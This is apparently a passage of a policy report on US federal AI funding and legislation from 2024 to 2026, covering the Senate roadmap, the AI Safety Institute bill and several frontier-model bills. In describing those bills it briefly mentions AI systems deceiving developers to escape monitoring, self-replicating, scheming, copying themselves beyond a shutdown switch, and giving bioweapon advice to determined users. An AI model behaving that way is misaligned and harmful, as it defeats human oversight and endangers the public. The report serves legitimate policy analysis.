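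CSIS argues that companies neglect research whose benefits they cannot keep for themselves, such as work on understanding how models reach their answers. Private AI investment of more than $109 billion in 2024 would not fill that gap. But Kak and Myers West feared that public money would strengthen the companies that sell computing power. The same program can fund neglected research and strengthen those companies, because a university team studying AI safety needs large amounts of computing, and a government that pays for it will often be paying a cloud company or Nvidia. Conditions on the grants could limit this, but the roadmap has none.

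### Why the roadmap could not provide the money

Under the Constitution, the government can spend money only if a law appropriates it. Congress passes these appropriations each year in twelve bills, several of which cover agencies on the senators' list. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), while two others fund the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. Each bill has its own subcommittee and spending limit, so a subcommittee that wants to give more to AI normally has to take the money from something else. An extra $29 billion would have equaled more than a third of the commerce, justice and science bill, which also pays for NASA, the FBI and federal prisons.

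The senators knew this, and asked appropriators to draft an emergency bill to fill the gap. Emergency money does not count toward the spending caps that Congress had imposed for fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The roadmap set an annual level of funding, but Schumer described the request on the floor as "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which made it sound like a single payment. Either version would have needed 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the Republican House, which had demanded the caps, and neither became law.

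One program on the senators' list received far less for fiscal year 2026 than its average yearly authorization. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $10 billion over five years, an average of $2 billion a year, for regional technology hubs, which help cities outside the main technology centers build up new industries. For 2026, Congress appropriated $41 million, about 2% of that average. The Senate Appropriations Committee described this as enough for up to two of the program's main grants.

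### What Congress provided

Congress had already settled spending for fiscal year 2024 when the roadmap came out, so the senators' first chance to influence spending was fiscal year 2025. For that year, Congress passed a stopgap law that ran to the end of the fiscal year instead of writing new spending bills. The law for 2026 came after a record-long government shutdown. President Trump signed it on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

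| Fiscal year | NIST | NIST's AI institute | NSF | NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.46 billion | up to $10 million | $9.1 billion | pilot run from NSF's general budget |
| 2025 | about $1.16 billion | no new sum specified | roughly $9 billion | pilot run from NSF's general budget |
| 2026 | $1.85 billion | up to $10 million | $8.75 billion | $30 million for the pilot |

The 2025 figure for NIST follows from a report in MeriTalk, a trade publication, that a House proposal of $1.28 billion would have been an increase of nearly $123 million. The figures for 2026 come mainly from Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

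NIST's large budget increase in 2026 had less to do with AI than it seems, because part of it paid for local projects requested by individual members of Congress, a kind of spending the 2025 law had left out. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. It set no minimum for the AI institute, which the Trump administration had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but allowed it up to $10 million of NIST's budget.

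The institute's budget ceiling was therefore the same in 2026 as in 2024, although the models it had to test were far more capable. It also has no law of its own authorizing a larger budget. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would provide such a law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

NSF's budget shrank while the sum Congress had authorized for it kept rising. For 2026, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized about $17.8 billion, more than twice what NSF received. The gap grew from about $6.5 billion in 2024 to about $9.1 billion in 2026. Appropriators still protected the agency. Trump had proposed cutting its budget by more than half, and Congress rejected that by 397 to 28 in the House and 82 to 15 in the Senate. Both parties were willing to defend existing science budgets, but that is a much smaller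 commitment than multiplying AI spending by ten.

The research resource came closest to what the senators had asked for. In January 2023, a federal task force had estimated that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The $30 million for 2026 was 7% of that annual amount. It kept the pilot running, but Congress had not passed the bill to make the program permanent.

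Funding for fiscal year 2027 is unsettled. In May 2026, the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) proposed cutting NIST's budget to $1.3 billion, about 30% less than the year before. It would raise CAISI's funding ceiling to $15 million, but part of that would have to fund a new grant program on securing AI chips and verifying their location. It would also raise the budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on those chips, from $235 million to $450 million. The roadmap had also asked for more money for the bureau, and of the senators' funding requests, this one best fits the priorities of a Republican House worried about China.

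Senators proposed more for science. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's total at $81.1 billion, compared with $77.3 billion in the House. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the Senate bill includes a modest increase for NSF. The two chambers have not agreed on a final version. In September they passed a stopgap that would keep the government open past the midterm elections, through 11 December 2026 (Marcia Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

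## How the AI bills of 2024 failed to pass

After publishing the roadmap, Schumer convened the Senate's committee chairs and urged them to send AI bills to the floor, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Commerce Committee, got ten through her committee on 31 July 2024. All ten lapsed when the 118th Congress ended five months later, although Congress passed a new version of one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in 2025. None of the ten would have let the government stop a company from releasing a frontier model as a general product. The bill that came closest, by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have set conditions for certain uses of AI.

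### A permanent AI Safety Institute

The Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), led by Cantwell and Todd Young, had unusually even support from the two parties. Its nine sponsors were four Democrats, four Republicans and an independent. They wanted to protect the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration had set up the institute within NIST without legislation, so a later president could close it. In July 2024 the Republican Party adopted a platform promising to repeal Biden's AI order, as MeriTalk noted.

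U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) gives the text that the committee approved. Its main provisions were:

- NIST would have to establish the institute within 90 days. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.
- NIST and the Energy Department would run a testing program with the national laboratories. It would give priority to security weaknesses, including AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks on its own and its use in chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Companies could volunteer their general-purpose models for testing.
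- The White House science office would choose 20 government datasets to improve and publish for training and evaluating AI.
- Agencies would run prize competitions for AI research and seek alliances with friendly countries on technical standards.
- The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would report on federal rules that held back AI innovation.

The institute could have used only public information or material that companies chose to provide, and it would have had to keep their confidential material secret. The bill specified that it gave NIST's director no new enforcement powers and that nothing in the testing program required anyone to disclose information. It also would not have written the reporting duties in Biden's order into law.

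The committee's text was also narrower than the version Cantwell had introduced in April. It left out the requirement that the institute write voluntary guidelines for tracking harm caused by AI and for making sure AI systems did not violate privacy and other rights.

Two days before the committee met, more than 45 companies and advocacy groups asked it to approve the bill. They warned that without an AI safety institute, the United States could lose to other countries its lead in setting AI standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the bill's backers.

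The bill imposed no duties on companies, so they had little to lose from it, and they stood to gain a common set of tests. Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights saw the lack of duties as the bill's weakness. He told Roll Call for *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* that safety standards help only if companies adopt them, and that the government does not make safety voluntary for cars, aircraft and medicines.

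### The markup of 31 July 2024

The committee had rescheduled its markup several times, Axios reported. When it met, it approved S. 4178 by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, had offered a series of amendments, most aimed at Biden's order or at the new institute.

The results below come from Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024), Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024) and Axios.

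| What Cruz proposed | Result |
|---|---|
| Cancel Biden's AI order | Failed, 14–12, on party lines |
| Replace the whole bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's order, the AI Bill of Rights or anything similar | Failed; no other senator supported it |
| Require both chambers to approve international agreements on AI policy | Failed; Young was the only Republican against it |
| Limit the Thune–Klobuchar bill to uses such as critical infrastructure and national security | Failed |
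| Ban federal AI guidance that promotes certain ideas about race, sex and fairness | Adopted |
| Put new checks on outside fellows and consultants who work on AI for agencies | Adopted |

Communications Daily reports that all the committee's Republicans voted to cancel the order, while Axios reports that only Cruz wanted the moratorium. These were most likely separate amendments. If so, the other Republicans were willing to end Biden's policy but not to bar similar policies for a decade. The moratorium would have restricted federal policy, unlike the ban on state AI laws that Congress debated in 2025.

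The party-line vote also implies that Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker voted to cancel the order while sponsoring a bill to keep the institute. Those positions are compatible, because the institute would no longer depend on the order if a statute established it.

Cruz's successful amendment on race and sex is best known for lines such as the one forbidding agencies to promote the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. It would also have stopped agencies from even recommending that developers check whether an AI system puts some groups at a disadvantage before putting it into use. Civil rights groups had asked for these checks at the Insight Forums. Democrats made a substantial concession by accepting the amendment to get the bill out of committee, but they did not win Cruz's support.

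The amendment on fellows followed Cruz's investigation of links between the Biden administration's staff and technology companies. Fellows at federal agencies would have to certify that they would not do work reserved for government officials, and inspectors general would report each year on who was paying them. Fellows in Senate offices were not covered. Nextgov described the amendment more strongly than its text supports, writing that it would keep people linked to large technology companies out of AI policy work.

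Cruz argued that AI legislation should be "incremental and targeted" and that strict rules would let China win the AI race. He called the existential dangers "all theoretical" and accused AI companies of exaggerating them. According to MeriTalk, he described S. 4178 as a plan for "a radical AI Safety Institute" run by White House officials and large technology companies. He also feared that officials would use international agreements to bring in European rules without Congress knowing. Cantwell replied that such agreements were not binding and that the institute's standards would support American industry.

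The text supports Cantwell on enforcement. Cruz had a better argument about indirect effects, since other agencies can turn a voluntary NIST standard into a contract condition or a rule. But Congress could have addressed that by limiting how agencies used the standards, without abandoning the institute.

The committee had 14 votes to overrule him at the markup, but his objections mattered more afterward because a single senator can block unanimous consent on the floor. He said he would oppose the bills unless their sponsors changed them before they reached the floor, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2024).

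### The accountability bill and the others

Thune and Klobuchar's Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) was stricter on business users than any other AI bill the committee approved. Thune wanted "basic rules of the road" that would protect consumers while limiting government intervention, according to his office's *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (2024).

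The rules depended on how someone used an AI system, as IBM had recommended in May 2023. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) defines two regulated groups. "High-impact" systems decide whether people get housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. "Critical-impact" systems use biometric data to identify people without their consent, help run infrastructure such as power grids, or guide government decisions in criminal justice. A system belongs to either group only if it also poses a significant risk to safety or violates people's rights.

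Anyone deploying a high-impact system would have to send the Commerce Department a report beforehand and another every year. The report would explain what the system was for and how the organization measured and managed its risks. The department would not have to approve it. An organization that failed to file would be ordered to do so and could face penalties if it had not complied 15 days after the department notified it.

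The bill would have required a risk assessment for critical-impact systems and placed them under a certification scheme. When the sponsors introduced it in November 2023, they planned for companies to certify their own compliance with Commerce Department standards, so officials would not have had to license each system.

Frontier developers' one notable duty would have applied when they agreed to supply a model for a high-impact use. They would have had to give the customer information about the training data, the model's size and design, and its known or foreseeable abilities and risks. A bank using a frontier model to decide on mortgages could have demanded this information. The bill could have delayed a frontier model's use in a power grid or a court, but a company could have released the same model as a general chatbot without filing a report or obtaining a certificate.

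The committee broadened the bill in one respect. The original defined a significant risk as a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting harm, a test that few systems would have met. Under the revised definition, either a risk of severe harm or a high probability of substantial harm would be enough.

Apart from the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the other eight AI bills from the markup required less of AI companies. The votes are from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024), and most of the descriptions are from *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz.

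| Bill | What it would have done | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Make the national AI research resource permanent | 19–7 |
| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Have NIST write voluntary guidelines for independent checks of AI systems | Voice |
| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Have NIST and the Energy Department set up facilities for testing AI | Voice |
| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Fund scholarships and AI centers at community colleges and vocational schools | Voice |
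| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Provide training materials for small firms | Voice |
| Promoting United States Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Help American companies take part in setting technical standards | Voice |
| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | Voice |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (S. 4569) | Ban the publication of intimate images without consent and make platforms remove them | Voice |

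Mintz concluded that only the TAKE IT DOWN Act would have changed substantive law. S. 3312 would have done so too, through reporting duties that Mintz itself describes, but Mintz is right about the other bills. The cybersecurity company HackerOne praised the VET AI Act for requiring AI companies to work with outside testers, although the bill's guidelines were voluntary.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Cruz wrote with Klobuchar, shows that he did not oppose every duty on technology companies. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the House did not act in time, and the two senators had to reintroduce it the next year.

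### The election bills

Lawmakers had less time to pass the bills on election deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images of candidates, because the presidential election was in November. The Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired, approved three of these bills on 15 May 2024. One would have banned people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated recordings or images of federal candidates to influence an election. Another would have required a notice on political ads made largely with AI. The third would have provided guidelines for election officials.

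On 31 July, the day of the Commerce markup, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the notice requirement. Both were bipartisan, but other senators blocked them, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. Schumer then considered adding the election bills to the funding bill that Congress had to pass by the end of September. Congress passed a stopgap without them, and the country voted on 5 November with no new federal rules on deepfakes in campaigns.

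A week before Klobuchar's attempt, the Senate had unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. Few senators would want to defend such images, while rules on political ads raise free-speech questions and affect senators' own campaigns. The DEFIANCE Act still lapsed in the House, although Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had told Axios that December that Republican leaders there were committed to moving it.

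None of the election bills concerned how companies build, test or release frontier models.

### The lame-duck negotiations

In October, party leaders were considering an AI package for the weeks after the election. Bloomberg Law's *Year-End AI Bill Gains Momentum as Challenges in Congress Loom* (2024) reported that the package would support research and promote guidelines for using AI. S. 4178 was an obvious candidate for inclusion because the House had a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. The House bill would also have given the institute a legal basis, under a new name. Committees in both chambers had approved a version, so negotiators had two texts to reconcile.

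The sponsors hoped to add the measure to the annual defense bill. In October, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organizations wrote to Congress asking it to act before the end of the year. After the election, Obernolte was still "highly confident" that at least part of the bill would move, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. Mike Rounds had added his name to the Senate bill the week before, arguing that agencies should share one group of AI experts because they could not all hire their own.

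Others doubted that the bill would pass or do much good. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House task force, told NOTUS that Republicans would not support anything that might cost money or look like regulation. Neither version included dedicated funding, and he thought the legislation would be "just noise" without more money.

MacKenzie's *The Lame Duck Dozen* listed 12 AI bills that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation considered easy to pass. All had committee approval and sponsors from both parties, and the group expected each to cost less than $50 million. S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 headed the list.

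Schumer announced on the Senate floor on 10 December that the negotiations had failed. He said he and Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed that committees should keep working on AI legislation for that year (Congressional Record, 2024). He said the two parties had reached "significant compromises", but Senate Republicans "chose to walk away" after the November elections. He did not say which compromises or which Republicans he meant. He thanked Young and Rounds as excellent partners, and later in the speech blamed only a "handful" of Republicans.

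Cruz said he had never agreed to the bills. According to Axios, he saw S. 4178 and similar measures as an extension of the Biden administration's and Democrats' approach to regulation. Objections from him and a few other Republicans were enough to keep the bills out of must-pass legislation. Negotiators on the defense bill usually ask the senior members of both parties on the relevant committee to approve an outside measure, so Cruz, as the senior Republican on Commerce, had more influence over such a request than an ordinary senator.

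The record supports parts of both accounts. Cruz had announced his opposition in July, so he did not abandon a deal in November. But the election made it much easier for Republicans to refuse one, because they had won the presidency and the Senate, and Cruz would chair the committee from January. If they waited, they could write their own bill or choose not to pass one. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had told Roll Call in mid-November that Republicans might "hit pause" for this reason, since some thought the institute's role was too broad.

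Young told Axios that nobody had ever offered a "substantive objection" to the bill, and he was willing to rename or edit it. Cruz had made several at the markup, but Young was right that the bill imposed no duties on companies.

Schumer could in theory have scheduled a separate vote on S. 4178, but he needed nine Republican votes, only four Republicans had sponsored the bill, and floor time was scarce. In the same speech on 10 December, he said the Senate would spend that week confirming more of Biden's nominees. They needed only a simple majority, which Democrats would lose in January. He therefore had a strong reason to use the time on nominations instead of a bill that would still have needed to pass the House.

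The Senate approved the final defense bill, which did not include S. 4178, on 18 December. On the same day, Cantwell formally reported S. 4178 and S. 3312 to the Senate, 20 weeks after her committee had approved them. That made the bills available for a floor vote, but only 16 days remained before they lapsed. The delay probably did not cause the bills to fail, because leaders could have added the text to the defense bill without the formal report if Cruz and the other opponents had agreed.

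The largest AI companies asked Congress to pass S. 4178, and a Republican who distrusted their motives helped stop it, so industry influence does not explain the bill's failure well. The companies' support is weaker evidence of how they would have treated a bill with binding duties.

### The House task force and what came next

The House task force on AI, led by Obernolte and Lieu, published its report on 17 December, the day before the Senate passed the defense bill. The task force recommended that Congress proceed in small steps and let existing agencies handle AI in their own fields. It found little evidence at the time for restricting models that anyone can download, and it did not propose licenses or mandatory safety tests for frontier models.

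This was close to the incremental approach Cruz had called for in July, even though half the task force's members were Democrats. Axios had reported the week before that Democrat Anna Eshoo said the report repeatedly mentioned the CREATE AI Act, which she had introduced in the House. However, the report came too late to help the bill.

The sponsors of several bills promised to try again in 2025. Young and Cantwell did not reintroduce theirs until February 2026, according to *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Hickenlooper's office. The new bill, S. 3952, used the institute's new name, CAISI.

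The institute had therefore survived both the repeal of Biden's order and the failure of S. 4178, but it was still small. The Software & Information Industry Association says in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* that the institute's British counterpart has ten times its staff and funding. A president or commerce secretary could still close CAISI without asking Congress, and its standards would remain voluntary under the new bill.

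## Bills to regulate the most capable AI models, 2023 to 2026

Some members of Congress wanted more than the voluntary standards in most of the 2024 bills. Between September 2023 and December 2026, they wrote at least seven proposals to regulate frontier models directly, through licenses, mandatory tests or the power to block a release. Neither chamber has passed any of them. The two strictest appeared in the week ending 4 December 2026, a month before the 119th Congress ends.

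### The choices every bill has to make

Several of these proposals define the models they cover by the number of calculations used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁶, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before training starts, so they can tell by then whether the law will apply. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing, so the threshold needs regular updating.

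Someone then has to test the model. Developers know their own models best but earn money by releasing them. Private evaluators need the developer's cooperation and usually its funding. Government testers take no fee from the developer, but their agency must compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

A bill can place light or heavy duties on developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety plans. A company with only that duty still decides how much risk is acceptable, whereas officials make that decision if they set a binding safety standard.

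Bills also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. A licensing law bars a company from releasing a model until an official approves it, so an understaffed agency delays releases. If a law only lets officials block models, a company can release one unless they act, and an understaffed agency may fail to block a dangerous model.

Finally, a bill has to set penalties large enough to matter to very rich companies and say whether states can keep or pass stricter laws. The table compares the main proposals.

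| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Main duty on developers | Who could stop a release, and penalties | Stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Advanced general-purpose models; high-risk uses | Developers, with audits by a new independent body | Get a license | The new body, by refusing a license; lawsuits over harm | No override proposed |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations, and general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field | A federal oversight body | Give notice before training; get a license before release | The oversight body | No override proposed |
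| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), 2025 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Take part in testing and hand over information | Release banned only if the developer does not cooperate; at least $1 million a day | No override |
| Original FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Developers; licensed private verifiers for the largest | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Commerce secretary, in an emergency; up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an order | States could not add duties on the same subjects |
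| Revised FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Advanced models | Private verifiers | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Kept |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Models with the most advanced abilities | Negotiators disagreed | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Overridden |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Private verifiers | Get approval before release | Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Kept |
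| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Frontier models | Government evaluators inside companies | Meet federal safety standards | Commerce secretary; civil penalties and liability for harm | Kept |

### Licensing proposals in the 118th Congress

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley's one-page framework of September 2023 proposed an independent body to license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or AI for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. It would have required companies to test models before release, manage their risks and report accidents. It would also have let the body audit applicants and let people harmed by AI sue. The senators did not say what test result would make a company lose its license, and they never introduced the framework as a single bill.

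In April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King sent the AI Working Group a narrower plan. It dealt only with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, leaving out bias, privacy and deepfakes. A developer would have had to notify the government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, protect the model from theft, and get a license before releasing it. The license could have limited how widely the company shared the model, for example by allowing a paid service but not a free download. Companies selling large amounts of computing power would have had to check their customers' identities.

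The four senators suggested that the regulator could be a new agency, a council of existing agencies, or a department such as Commerce or Energy, but did not choose one.

On 19 December 2024, the four and Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616). By then they had chosen the Commerce Department to house a new AI Safety Review Office, which would have examined frontier models before release. The bill lapsed 15 days later, and Romney retired from the Senate the same day. With so little time left, the sponsors presumably meant it as a model for the next Congress.

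### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which left licensing for later. Under the bill, the Energy Department, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, would first test frontier models and then propose permanent rules.

The department would have 90 days to start the program. Its testers would try to make models misbehave, using methods at least as strong as those they expected attackers to use, and would give developers formal risk reports. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a company could not release a model, even as a free download, unless it was complying with the program. The penalty for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

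A company would comply by taking part and handing over what the department asks for. It would not have to get a good result, so it could legally release a model that the testers had found dangerous. The bill would give the government information it now gets only from companies that volunteer it, but no general power to act on that information.

Congress would have to pass a second law to grant that power. The text on Congress.wiki requires the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The plan would have to draw on what the tests found about dangers such as self-replication, scheming and the automation of AI development. Basing the plan on test results is a reasonable answer to Martin Casado's objection to regulating on speculation.

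In September 2026, the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. They argued that groups of AI agents hacking into public websites had removed any doubt about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The leaders did not schedule a vote before the election recess.

### The FRONTIER Act

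The most detailed bill, the FRONTIER Act, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan circulated in June 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's frontier-safety provisions as a separate bill, with two more members from each party. They also tightened some provisions, cutting the proposed deadline for companies to report a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

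The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duties, which add up as a developer grows:

- Any developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, including the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. It must also report critical incidents, such as theft of the model, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.
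- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also register with the government, publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department.

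An auditor checks that the company followed its plan, while a verifier judges whether the plan is good enough. Under the bill, a plan is good enough if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control.

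This test is loose, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits outweigh even a substantial chance of disaster. Two competent verifiers could also disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of order. A provisional order would last 45 days and could be based on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days and need a full written finding. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Willfully defying an order would be a crime.

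Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* called the commerce secretary's emergency power unique. But the same section would bar every other federal official from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the secretary chose not to act.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise, but not lower, the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. Raising them would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. If a more efficient method produced a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could lower the computing threshold to cover it.

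Trahan has since put forward a revised version. Unlike the original, it would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It still relies on private verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill, which leaves it for now without its most important Republican supporter.

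### A Senate draft with a duty of care

Republicans John Thune, now the majority leader, and Ted Cruz negotiated a different bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar in September 2026. It would regulate the most advanced models themselves, whereas Thune and Klobuchar's 2024 bill addressed uses of AI.

Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, gives the bill's terms as Senate aides and others described them to Reuters. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

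A duty of care requires a company to take sensible precautions without specifying which tests to run, so the standard can rise as safety methods improve. Its weakness is that a court often judges those precautions only after someone has suffered harm, and a catastrophe might leave nobody able to pay for the damage. The power to block a release would address this weakness, but the negotiators had not agreed how strong that power should be or who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.

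*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week. On 9 October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) described the Thune–Klobuchar bill as still far from a deal.

### MONITOR and SAFE

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, which Targeted News Service carried. In September, he had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that the law should require every company to accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

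Schiff's MONITOR bill would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, reviving the license that Altman proposed in 2023. Private verifiers would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, also describes the administration's nominally voluntary reviews as effectively a licensing system. If so, the bill would change less for companies than it seems to, though a president could no longer drop the reviews at will.

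House members Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Maloy also wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

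Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills they compare. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company used it internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models harmed other people through actions nobody intended.

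Testing before internal use matters because a company can do a lot with a model it never sells, including using it to build the next one. SAFE is the first bill to address such internal use directly. Under the bill, CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into developing frontier models. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

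In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had sent senators a list of minimum requirements for any federal law: binding safety standards written by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to set stricter rules. The SAFE draft comes closest to meeting all of them. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the requirement for binding standards, and the Senate draft does not meet the one on state laws.

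### Shutdown switches and a ban

Other members want a way to shut down dangerous AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). In September, Republican senator John Kennedy announced his own shutdown bill.

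A shutdown switch works only on computers the developer controls. Once people have downloaded a model, or it has copied itself elsewhere, the developer cannot turn off every copy. A shutdown law would therefore help most with models that developers run as online services.

Bernie Sanders, an independent, proposed the most far-reaching of these bills. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). It would be the first of these proposals to ban a kind of AI instead of setting conditions for it.

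### One model under three bills

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue and $30 billion in AI spending over three years trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ operations. The company's own tests show that the model usually refuses to help with biological weapons, but a determined user can sometimes get useful advice. The company wants to release the model as a paid chatbot. Assume each law has been in force long enough for all its rules to apply.

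Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company would have to enter the model in the Energy Department's program and give the testers the information they wanted. The testers would probably find the same weakness and describe it in their risk report. The company could then release the model unchanged, and officials would need some other law to stop it, even though they knew about the danger.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, the company would fall into the top group and would need a current registration, a published safety plan and a licensed verifier. It could release its model without anyone's permission, but it would have to publish its test results by the day of release. It could redact details that endangered the public.

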